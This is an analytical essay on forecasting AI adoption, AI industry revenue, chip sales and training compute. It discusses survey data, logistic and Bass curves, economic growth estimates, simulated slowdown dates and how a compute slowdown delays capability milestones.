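The best official source on AI use by American firms is a Census Bureau survey that goes out every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the results. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the last six surveys and found a share of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

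The Bureau has changed its question twice, so forecasters can't treat the figures as one series. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". EIG, an American think tank, reports that adoption by that definition rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Joining those figures to the new ones would make adoption appear to jump by 70% in two months. Since October 2026, after an executive order, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence". The first two results with that wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have had little effect.

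Estimates of AI adoption depend on which firms or workers are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with two much higher ones. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said that their organisations regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", although Ramp's data cover only its own customers.

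Surveys of workers also disagree. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that 40.5% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) puts the same survey's figure three months earlier at 45.2%. With around 3,500 workers per round, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, so summer holidays or a change in who answered may have contributed. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that Gallup found 52% using AI in the second quarter, but only 15% using it daily.

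Use per user looks flat or fast-growing depending on whether it is measured in hours or tokens. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August. Since 40.5% of them used it, the average user spent about 13% of their working hours on it, or five hours of a forty-hour week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, finds that weekly hours per work user haven't grown since late 2024. But Alphabet's models process four times as many tokens as they did a year ago.

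The number of firms using AI is a poor indicator of revenue because spending varies so much between firms. In October 2026 the median company in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Among the 1% of companies that spent the most, the median was $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the companies account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this sample.

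Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they regularly did with AI. Adoption was highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%, and zero for driving trucks. Only 2.8% of tasks had adoption rates above 50%. The distribution implies that, on average, about 20% of the workers who do a task regularly use AI for it.

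| Measure | Latest figure | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 25.0% (November 2026) | 17.3% a year earlier |
| US workers using generative AI at work | 40.5% (August 2026) | 40.7% in November 2025 |
| Working time that users spend with AI | about 13% (August 2026) | roughly flat since late 2024 |
| Work tasks done with AI, US average | about 20% (August 2025 to May 2026) | no earlier data |
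| Yearly revenue rate, OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion (August 2026) | $30 billion in January |

### Logistic and Bass curves

Forecasters usually project the share of users with a logistic curve. For a share A and a ceiling K, it can be written as:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth in percentage points is fastest at t₀ and then slows.

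The logistic curve assumes that people adopt a product only because others already have it. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt on their own:

dA/dt = (p + q × A/K) × (K − A)

The second bracket is the group that hasn't adopted yet but eventually will. Each year a fraction p of them adopt without any influence from other users, for example because their software supplier adds an AI feature. The term q × A/K represents imitation, which strengthens as adoption spreads. Starting from zero users, the solution is:

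A(t) = K × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

In the Bass model, adoption grows fastest ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are fairly typical values for consumer products, that is 6.2 years. If p is zero and some people already use the product, the model becomes a logistic curve with r = q.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Both models need a value for the ceiling K, and early data barely constrain it. For any chosen K, ln(A/(K − A)) should rise in a straight line, so a forecaster can fit the other two parameters by ordinary regression. For the 24 Census surveys with the same wording, from November 2025 to October 2026, a ceiling of 40% gives r = 0.81 a year and a midpoint in April 2026, while a ceiling of 90% gives r = 0.51 a year and a midpoint in October 2028.

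| Date | Census figure | Curve with 40% ceiling | Curve with 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 17.3% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| April 2026 | 19.8% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| October 2026 | 24.6% | 23.7% | 23.9% |
| October 2027 | – | 31% | 34% |
| October 2028 | – | 35% | 45% |
| October 2030 | – | 39% | 66% |
| October 2035 | – | 40% | 88% |

Over the period with data, the two curves differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. That is much smaller than the noise in the survey, whose adoption estimate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks in early 2026. But by 2035, adoption is more than twice as high on one curve as on the other.

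The curves agree because a logistic curve grows by r × A × (1 − A/K) a year, where r is the underlying growth rate, A is adoption and K is the ceiling. At 20% adoption, that is 0.81 × 20 × 0.50 = 8.1 points with the low ceiling and 0.51 × 20 × 0.78 = 8.0 points with the high one, so the faster rate almost exactly offsets the lower ceiling. Forecasters can distinguish the two only by the bend in the curve, which is tiny over one year. The Bass model makes this even harder because it adds a third parameter to fit.

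The data bend upwards more than either curve, which counts somewhat against the 40% ceiling. But a few months of faster growth could also come from a popular new product. If adoption follows one of these curves, the gap between them should be large enough to see by late 2027, unless the Bureau changes the question again.

Forecasters have already mistaken a pause in adoption for a ceiling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used Census data from late 2025 to argue that business adoption was flat, with the employment-weighted share down one percentage point to 11%. The Census Bureau then broadened the question, so we can't know how adoption would have changed on the old measure, but on the new one it has risen by more than 40%. The pause in Europe was longer. According to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), adoption among EU firms with at least ten employees rose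 only from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, then reached 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, so a logistic curve fitted in 2023 would have put the ceiling far too low.

Firms' plans are a better guide to the next six months than any fitted curve. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned in early 2025 to use AI within six months, and that about 9% were using it by the end of June. In the survey rounds behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms' answers implied 22% adoption within six months, and the Census figures for mid-May to late July 2026 were between 20.6% and 21.8%. Plans can't show where adoption will level off either, but they can show a slowdown one or two quarters before it happens.

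### How economists treat adoption over ten years and beyond

Economic forecasts turn adoption into growth by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the savings on that work. Bick and colleagues write the gain in productivity as:

gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of work × adoption rate × productivity gain for users)

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts and their main assumptions. The estimates of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

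The lowest is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, from 2024. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of US tasks, that automating 23% of those will be profitable within ten years, and that it saves 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the gain over the decade is:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.71%

All four factors are fixed. The calculation gives a single change in the level of productivity after ten years and doesn't project the path to it or the years that follow. The result is proportional to each factor, so if automation were profitable for 50% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, the gain would be 1.5%.

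The OECD's 2024 forecast assumes a fixed cost saving of 30% and varies adoption and how gains spread between industries. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth for a decade, or 2.5% to 6% in total. Like Acemoglu, the OECD makes no forecast for the second decade. If the upper rate continued for another ten years, the total would be 13%, compared with 6% if the gains stopped after the first decade.

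The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is the only one of the three to forecast that AI's boost to growth will fade. Its 2025 projection assumes that 40–50% of workers use AI by the end of the first decade and that only 23% of exposed tasks ever become profitable to automate. Labour savings grow from 25% to 40% over several decades. AI's contribution to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then shrinks as adoption saturates. In the projection, AI raises productivity by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075.

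| Forecast | Held fixed | When the boost fades | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Exposure, profitable share, savings | Not modelled after ten years | 0.71% in ten years |
| OECD (2024) | Savings per task | Not modelled after ten years | 2.5–6% in ten years |
| Penn Wharton | Exposure, profitable share | After 2032 | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

The fade hardly affects Penn Wharton's figure for 2035, because the boost peaks only three years earlier. If the boost stayed at 0.2 percentage points a year instead of fading, the gain by 2075 would be about 9.5% rather than 3.7%. Over ten years, the assumptions about tasks and savings matter far more than when the boost fades.

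Some of these assumptions already look too low. Penn Wharton expected 40–50% of workers to use AI after a decade, but the Harvard survey found usage in that range by 2026. Workers also report that AI saves 2.1% of all working hours. If they turned all of that time into output, costs would fall by about 1.2%, more than Acemoglu expected in ten years. The actual reduction may be smaller, since people can overestimate the time they save or spend it on something else. The reported savings are also growing slowly, from 1.6% of hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

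In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast a productivity boost of about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, starting only after widespread adoption. In earlier productivity booms, about half of businesses had adopted the technology by the time the boom began. The Census measure reaches 50% in early 2029 on the curve with a 90% ceiling, but it never does on the curve with a 40% ceiling, and in that case the boost would never start.

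The largest forecasts in Cunningham's collection assume that AI will keep improving until it can do nearly all work. They include Epoch AI's GATE and a forecast by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth reaches 18% a year if full automation takes 20 years. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton instead assume that the set of tasks AI can affect stays largely fixed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, most economists expect much better AI by 2030 but an economy close to its historical trend, and they give an exceptionally rapid scenario a 14% chance.

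### Extending the revenue of AI companies

Revenue extrapolations give much more dramatic results. In the earlier example, in which $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 grows 4.1-fold a year, revenue reaches $100 trillion after:

ln(100,000/20) / ln(4.1) = 8.52/1.41 = 6.0 years

That gives the end of 2031. The exact target hardly matters, since halving it to $50 trillion moves the date by only six months.

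Besides the range of work that AI could do, the reason to extend the trend is that growth has not steadily slowed so far. In August 2026 the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion, more than twice what the extrapolation gives for that month. Extrapolating from $105 billion at the same growth rate moves the date for reaching $100 trillion only about six months earlier, to mid-2031.

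The case against $100 trillion in annual revenue is that it equals $12,500 for every person alive, not far below world output per person. Even if everyone used AI, revenue per user would have to grow more than a hundredfold. Total revenue would have to rise 12% every month to reach $100 trillion by 2031. Spending by American companies in Ramp's data rose far less in October 2026, by 1.65%, equivalent to 22% a year, though that is a single month from one group of customers.

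Falling prices help explain the gap. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 21% in October. If all their AI spending had gone on tokens, they would have bought 29% more tokens for 1.65% more money. Much of the spending goes on subscriptions, so the true increase in volume was probably smaller. Spending is also shifting toward customer support, for which companies often choose cheaper models. Its share of classified AI spending grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

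Damping has an enormous effect at this growth rate. Without it, revenue would grow from $105 billion in August 2026 to $122 trillion five years later. If the logarithm of the growth factor shrinks by 20% a year (φ = 0.8), revenue is $4.7 trillion in 2031 and eventually levels off at $30 trillion. If it shrinks by 30% a year, revenue is $1.6 trillion in 2031 and levels off below $3 trillion. The revenue data so far give no reason to prefer one of these values over another.

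### Nvidia's revenue and the automation of remote work

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, prefers to extrapolate Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and its customers include large technology companies as well as AI developers. Erdil compares its revenue with the wages of everyone whose job could be done from home. Labour receives about 60% of US output and these jobs account for 46% of wages, which gives $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so a simple worldwide estimate is $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

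Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years if extrapolated exponentially from April 2025, but would take about 250 years if extrapolated linearly. The linear estimate assumes that Nvidia keeps adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue every quarter, or $80 billion a year, as it had since early 2023.

Erdil finds both the exponential and the linear reading implausible. The exponential reading doesn't fit how booms usually end. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, to $800 billion in 2000, but adjusted for inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Erdil also doubts the linear reading, because AI might automate enough of the economy to speed up growth in everything, including chip production. Erdil therefore proposes a projection between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

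One formula covers all three readings:

x(t) = x₀ × (1 + k × r × t)^(1/k)

Here x₀ is starting revenue, r is the initial growth rate and k describes how quickly growth slows as revenue rises. With k = 1, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles, so revenue grows linearly. As k approaches zero, growth becomes exponential. If the growth rate falls 30% each time revenue doubles, k = 0.51.

The table starts from the roughly $100 billion that Erdil says customers spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024. The exponential and middle paths begin by growing 89% a year, the rate needed to reach $20 trillion in late 2032.

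| Path | Sales in 2026 | Sales in 2030 | Reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $80 billion more each year | $260 billion | $580 billion | around 2270 |
| Growth falls 30% per doubling | $270 billion | $830 billion | late 2060s |
| Exponential | $360 billion | $4.6 trillion | late 2032 |

SemiAnalysis forecast in November 2026 that spending on accelerators from all makers would be $392 billion in 2026 and $923 billion in 2030. Nvidia would need two-thirds of the 2026 total to match the linear path and 91% to match the exponential one. It is the dominant supplier, so its share is probably somewhere in between. The 2030 figure is close to the middle path and far below the exponential one, but SemiAnalysis had just cut its forecast for that year by 40%.

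Erdil's own median for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years, much earlier than the middle path in the table. Erdil bases it on a separate estimate of when the world's AI chips will have more computing power than all human brains. Erdil also puts the chance of automation within ten years at about 30%, which still gives the exponential reading considerable weight.

Later data contradict one part of the argument. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, a figure that hadn't grown since ChatGPT's release, and saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before broad automation. Dividing the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone by the world's stock of chips gives a lower figure, but it has clearly grown, from about $1,000 at the start of 2025 to $1,500 a year later. By August 2026 it was about $3,000, if the stock kept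 growing 2.6-fold a year. Some of the increase comes from these two companies gaining a larger share of the industry's revenue. The rest suggests that revenue can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because better models bring in more revenue per chip.

### A rule for each measure

**The share of people or firms using AI should level off.** The data can't identify the ceiling, so a forecast needs several. For the Census measure, 40%, 65% and 90% are reasonable low, middle and high cases, and firms' own plans can guide the first six months. Each ceiling applies only to the population it was chosen for. A 90% ceiling makes sense for the Census measure, but McKinsey's respondents are already close to 90%.

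**The share of tasks done with AI should also level off, at a ceiling that rises with AI capability.** In the model that Bick and colleagues use, a worker adopts AI for a task when the gain outweighs the money, effort or risk involved. Better AI raises the gain, so more workers adopt it. They also find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which would raise the average share for some years even if AI stopped improving. With today's systems, the 61% adoption rate of the most AI-assisted task is a generous ceiling for the average across all tasks, but a forecast that assumes much more capable AI needs a higher one.

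**Forecasts should damp growth in use per user, except when use is measured in hours.** Hours per user have been flat for almost two years, so holding them constant is the simplest choice. Tokens and dollars per user have grown too fast for a forecast to extend their trends for ten years, but both still have a lot of room to grow. The top tenth of companies in Ramp's data spend $801 per employee a month, 49 times the median. Many of the heaviest spenders are technology and finance companies, so most firms will probably never catch up with them.

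**Revenue should come from price and capability, with the trend as a check.** A simple version is:

revenue = wages for the work AI could do × share of it that AI does × price of AI as a fraction of the wage

If remote work wages total $20 trillion, Erdil's figure, today's AI revenue of $105 billion is 0.5% of them. If AI did half of this work at half the cost of a person, revenue would be $5 trillion. If it did all of the work but competition pushed the price down to 5% of the wage, revenue would be only $1 trillion. AI could therefore automate all remote work while revenue stayed far below $20 trillion, which makes any revenue threshold a poor test of what AI can do. The formula leaves out work that nobody pays people to do today, such as checking every line of a company's old software for security flaws, so a forecaster who expects a lot of such work should add a separate term for it.

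## Treating the date of the slowdown as uncertain

Spending forecasts, affordability and chip supply point to a slowdown starting between 2028 and the early 2030s, and some of the arguments allow later dates. A forecaster who picks one date gets a single figure for 2035 that looks far more certain than it is. If compute grows fourfold a year before the slowdown and 1.3-fold a year after it, each year of delay multiplies the 2035 figure by 4/1.3, or about three.

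Slowdowns are hard to date even in hindsight. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed in the 2010s. Its best estimate is 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019, but the estimate depends on which models are included and which type of curve is fitted. That interval spans almost three years even with data from both sides of the slowdown, so a forecast of a future slowdown needs a wider one.

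### From one date to a distribution

The alternative is to give each possible date a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 2028 a 40% chance, 2031 a 40% chance and 2035 a 20% chance, with the growth rates above:

| Switch date | Probability | Growth in compute, 2026 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 4² × 1.3⁷ = 100-fold |
| 2031 | 40% | 4⁵ × 1.3⁴ = 2,900-fold |
| 2035 | 20% | 4⁹ = 262,000-fold |

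The median is 2,900, because the lowest outcome has only 40% of the probability and the lowest two together have 80%. The mean is 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 2,900 + 0.2 × 262,000, or about 54,000.

Three dates are enough to show the method, but they make the median jumpy. If the chance of a 2028 switch rose from 40% to 51%, the median would drop from 2,900 to 100. A simulation avoids this by spreading the probability over many dates:

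1. Choose a probability distribution for the switch date.
2. Choose distributions for the growth rates before and after the switch.
3. Draw one value from each and calculate the driver year by year.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Sort the results for each forecast year. The middle one is the median, and the results 10% and 90% of the way up the list enclose an 80% interval.

The distribution in step 1 can come from an uncertain ceiling. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, each simulation draws a growth rate for spending on the largest training run and a ceiling on that spending as a share of world output, and the switch date follows from the two. In the model's printed specification, spending starts at $60 million in 2023 and grows about 63% a year in the central case. At that rate, it would reach the low end of the 80% interval for the ceiling around 2035 and the high end around 2045.

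Newer figures make those dates earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year from there, spending reaches the low ceiling in mid-2028 and the high one in early 2032. Because spending would grow so fast, a difference of about 100-fold between the ceilings changes the date by less than four years.

### Median, mean or probability

In the three-date example, the mean is higher than the outcome in 80% of cases. Almost 98% of the mean comes from the 2035 switch, the least likely case, so it mostly reflects the forecaster's opinion about that case. Moving half of the probability of a 2035 switch to 2031 would cut the mean to about 28,000 and leave the median at 2,900.

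The mean is still the right figure when costs or benefits are proportional to the amount of compute, and it is the only average that can be summed across companies or regions. But it is a poor description of what will probably happen.

| Purpose | What to report | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the likely level | Median, with an interval | 2,900-fold |
| Adding up costs or demand in proportion to compute | Mean | 54,000-fold |
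| Preparing for a dangerous or expensive threshold | Probability of passing it | 60% for 1,000-fold, 20% for 100,000-fold |
| Estimating an effect that depends on the logarithm of compute | Average of the logarithms, converted back | 1,900-fold |

The forecaster would also get the last figure by replacing the distribution with a single switch at its average date, in mid-2030. That result is 29 times lower than the mean. For the same reason, a forecaster who feeds compute into another model, such as one for capabilities, should run that model on every draw and summarize the results at the end.

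A forecast of a date may not have a mean. Epoch AI's 2023 model estimates when developers could train transformative AI, which it defines as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The 10th percentile is 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084. In 9% of runs, developers can't train such AI by 2100, so a mean date would depend on an arbitrary choice of year for those runs, but the median doesn't.

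### Epoch AI's 2022 simulation

The projection in which training compute gradually returns to its pre-2010 trend is a full example of this method. Epoch AI first repeated a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey with its own newer data to estimate how long compute could keep doubling every six months before spending exceeded what the economy could support. The answer depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper, because developers have to raise spending faster if prices fall more slowly.

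| Scenario | Weight | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts another | Reversion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 75% | 12 years | 8 years | about 2030 |
| Middle of the road | 20% | 7 years | 12 years | about 2034 |
| Bullish | 5% | 4 years | 18 years | about 2040 |

Specialized hardware accounts for about three of the extra years in the middle scenario and six in the bullish one. Each scenario is a spread of dates around the one shown. Epoch AI combined the three scenarios into one distribution using its best-guess weights. It then simulated 10,000 paths, each with its own reversion date and with growth rates estimated from a random resample of the historical data.

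| Year | Median projection for the largest run (FLOP) | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 6 |
| 2030 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 600 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁴ | 300,000 |
| 2050 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10³¹ to 7 × 10³⁸ | 12 million |

Epoch AI compared these paths with six estimates by Ajeya Cotra of the compute needed to train a transformative model. The projection passes the lowest estimate in August 2030 and the median estimate in August 2046 (95% interval: June 2039 to July 2060). Epoch AI described the results as projections of past trends, not as its best guess about the future.

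The projection for 2025 was too low. Epoch AI later estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Grok 4 used roughly six times the median projection and more than three times the top of the range. It had already reached the bottom of the range for 2030. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Grok 4 came out in July. If the projection refers to January, another half-year of growth raises the median to 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Grok 4 is still above the range.

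The Grok 4 estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, but it would have to be more than three times too high for the true figure to fall within the original range. Other developers' models were closer to the projection. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵, just under the median, and its speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, just above the range.

By 2026 the gap had narrowed. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), an article about a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates, gives almost 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra. Interpolating the median projection to October 2026 gives 4–8 × 10²⁶, depending on whether the yearly figures refer to July or January. The largest known run had only doubled in about 15 months, far below the trend of fivefold growth a year.

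A period without a publicly known larger training run is weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers keep most training figures secret and new models don't always use more compute than earlier ones. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI attributes this largely to pressure to release it quickly.

These comparisons test only the near-term growth rate, not the reversion dates, since even the bearish scenario has fast growth until about 2030. Recent trends do provide some evidence on the scenarios themselves. At the recent pace of improvement in chip price-performance, computation would become ten times cheaper in just under six years. That is faster than in the middle scenario and about twice as fast as in the bearish one, which got 75% of the weight. But training compute has grown fivefold a year instead of fourfold, so spending would reach the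 limit of what is affordable sooner.

### Adding up a changing growth rate

The formula that Epoch AI printed for these paths contains an error that is easy to make in a spreadsheet. It calculates compute t years after 2022 as:

C(t) = C(2022) × e^(g(t) × t)

Here g(t) is the growth rate at time t, which falls as the reversion date approaches. The formula applies this rate to every year since 2022, including years when compute grew faster.

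Suppose a driver doubles every year for ten years and then grows 10% a year for another ten. The correct total is 2¹⁰ × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2,650-fold. Applying the later rate to all twenty years gives 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7-fold. This mistake also makes the driver appear to collapse when growth slows, from 1,024-fold after ten years to less than threefold (1.1¹¹) a year later.

The correct method is to add the logarithmic growth rates of the individual years and then convert the sum:

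C(t) = C(2022) × e^(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_t)

In a spreadsheet, this means multiplying each year's level by that year's growth factor to get the next level.

This problem is in the printed formula, and Epoch AI's code probably does the sum correctly. Epoch AI's median projection grows about 590-fold between 2025 and 2030. With a reversion date of 2030 and doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the printed formula would give only about 20-fold growth over those years, while the year-by-year sum would give about 200-fold. Later reversion dates and a somewhat faster long-run trend could account for the remaining difference.

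### Does a trend last as long again?

The rule of thumb that a trend lasts about as long again as it already has rests on an argument that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made well known in 1993. If nothing is special about the present, today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, so there is a 50% chance that the trend is in the first half. For a trend that has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least r more is:

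P = a / (a + r)

The median is r = a, which is the rule of thumb, but the middle 50% of outcomes ranges widely, from a third of the trend's age to three times its age. The boom in hyperscaler capex is roughly 3.6 years old, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of slowing between early 2028 and late 2037, a 25% chance of slowing earlier, and a 25% chance of slowing later.

A forecaster can get very different answers for parts of the same boom, depending on the starting point. If the deep learning boom in training compute began in 2010, it is about 17 years old at the end of 2026, which gives a median end date of 2043. Training compute for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which gives 2033. Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which gives 2029.

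The more serious weakness is that the rule uses no information about limits. It gives capex a 29% chance of growing 70% a year for another nine years, by which time capex would take up most of world output. Selection is also a problem, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become spectacular, and by then it may be closer to its end than it would be at a random moment.

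The rule is still useful as a starting distribution when a forecaster has little else. The forecaster can then remove simulated paths that break a known limit, such as a ceiling on spending, and rescale the remaining probabilities to 100%. In 2022, the rule would have given 2034 as the date of the slowdown in training compute growth. Epoch AI's calculation of affordable spending put most of the weight on about 2030, and an estimate of that kind deserves more trust than one based on the age of the trend.

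### Drivers that slow together

A simulation with several drivers also needs an assumption about whether they slow at the same time. Epoch AI's 2023 model draws spending growth, hardware progress and algorithmic progress separately, so a run with a low value for one is no more likely to have low values for the others. But these drivers share causes. If AI revenue disappointed, investors would fund fewer data centres, chip designers would have less money for new products, and AI companies would run fewer experiments to find better algorithms. A war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan would also slow several drivers at once.

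In a ten-year example of compute purchases, spending grows either 70% or 23% a year, and price-performance improves either 49% or 32% a year. The two rates for each factor are equally likely.

| Spending growth | Price-performance growth | Compute purchases after ten years | Probability if independent | Probability if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 10,900-fold | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 32% | 3,200-fold | 25% | 0% |
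| 23% | 49% | 430-fold | 25% | 0% |
| 23% | 32% | 130-fold | 25% | 50% |

Linking the two doubles the chances of the highest and lowest outcomes. It also raises the mean from about 3,700 to 5,500, although neither factor's forecast has changed. When factors are drawn independently, a slow one can cancel a fast one, which makes the resulting interval too narrow. This cancelling increases with the number of factors in the model.

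Scenarios that set every input to its extreme treat the inputs as moving together. Epoch AI's projection of how many large models developers will release has a conservative and an aggressive version, built from extremes of three inputs, including investment in the largest training run. If each low extreme had a 10% chance and the inputs were independent, the chance of all three occurring together would be 0.1%. If the inputs always moved together, it would be 10%. Without a stated correlation, a reader can't tell how likely such a scenario is.

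A simple way to link drivers is to draw one common switch date in each run, then add a smaller random shift for each driver. Drivers that depend heavily on investor confidence get small shifts, and those with mostly separate causes get larger ones. Some drivers move in opposite directions, as when weaker demand lowers chip makers' margins and makes computation cheaper just as spending slows.

Correlation also matters when a driver stops at whichever limit it reaches first. Suppose limits on money and chip supply each have a 50% chance of ending fast growth by 2030. The chance that at least one does so is 75% if the two are independent and 50% if they always occur together.

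### A table readers can check

A simulation's assumptions are hard to see in its code, so a forecast should come with a table that varies only the two most important ones. In the table below, compute grows fourfold a year from 2026 until the slowdown, and each column uses a different annual growth factor afterward. A factor of 1.3 roughly matches flat spending on improving chips, while 2.0 means spending also keeps rising.

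| Switch date | No growth afterward | 1.3-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year | 2.0-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16 | 100 | 430 | 2,000 |
| 2031 | 1,000 | 2,900 | 6,700 | 16,000 |
| 2033 | 16,000 | 28,000 | 42,000 | 66,000 |
| 2035 | 262,000 | 262,000 | 262,000 | 262,000 |

The switch date matters more than the later growth rate. In the 1.3 column, moving the switch from 2028 to 2035 raises the result 2,600-fold. Going from no later growth to doubling every year raises it 128-fold if the switch comes in 2028, but only fourfold if it comes in 2033. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the date first, unless the switch is likely to come early and leave the later rate many years to compound.

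Readers can also use the table to check whether their own conclusion depends on the disputed assumptions. For example, compute would grow at least 1,000-fold by 2035 if the switch came in 2031 or later, whatever happened afterward. If the switch came in 2028, compute would have to keep growing about 1.8-fold a year to reach that level by 2035.

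## What a compute slowdown does to capability dates and model counts

Readers of a forecast usually care more about when AI systems will be able to do a certain kind of work, or how many models a law will cover, than about compute itself. A compute slowdown affects both, and how much depends on how closely each one follows compute.

For capability, the simplest rule comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who concluded in November 2025 that the METR time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute growth halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. Growth is measured logarithmically here, so a drop from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving (4 = 2²).

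### From compute growth to time horizon growth

The derivation uses four quantities:

- Y, the METR time horizon
- C, the compute that goes into training
- E, the compute that goes into research experiments
- A, the gain from better algorithms, so that effective compute is A × C

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Writing g for the logarithmic growth rate of each quantity, this gives:

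g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%.

They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments, using a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If a developer ran the same number of experiments every year, A would keep rising and its growth rate would fall. The growth rate stays steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means:

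g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and the equations combine into:

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The terms multiplying g are constant, so time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Together, these values give a constant of 0.89. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. With this constant, that pace requires compute to grow 3.8-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.96-fold a year, half as fast in logarithmic terms, the time horizon would double every 14 months.

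### How long a slowdown delays a milestone

Suppose a milestone would arrive at date T on the old trend, and compute growth drops to a fraction r of its old rate at date s. At the switch, T − s years of progress at the old pace remain. At the slower pace they take (T − s)/r years, so:

delay = (T − s) × (1/r − 1)

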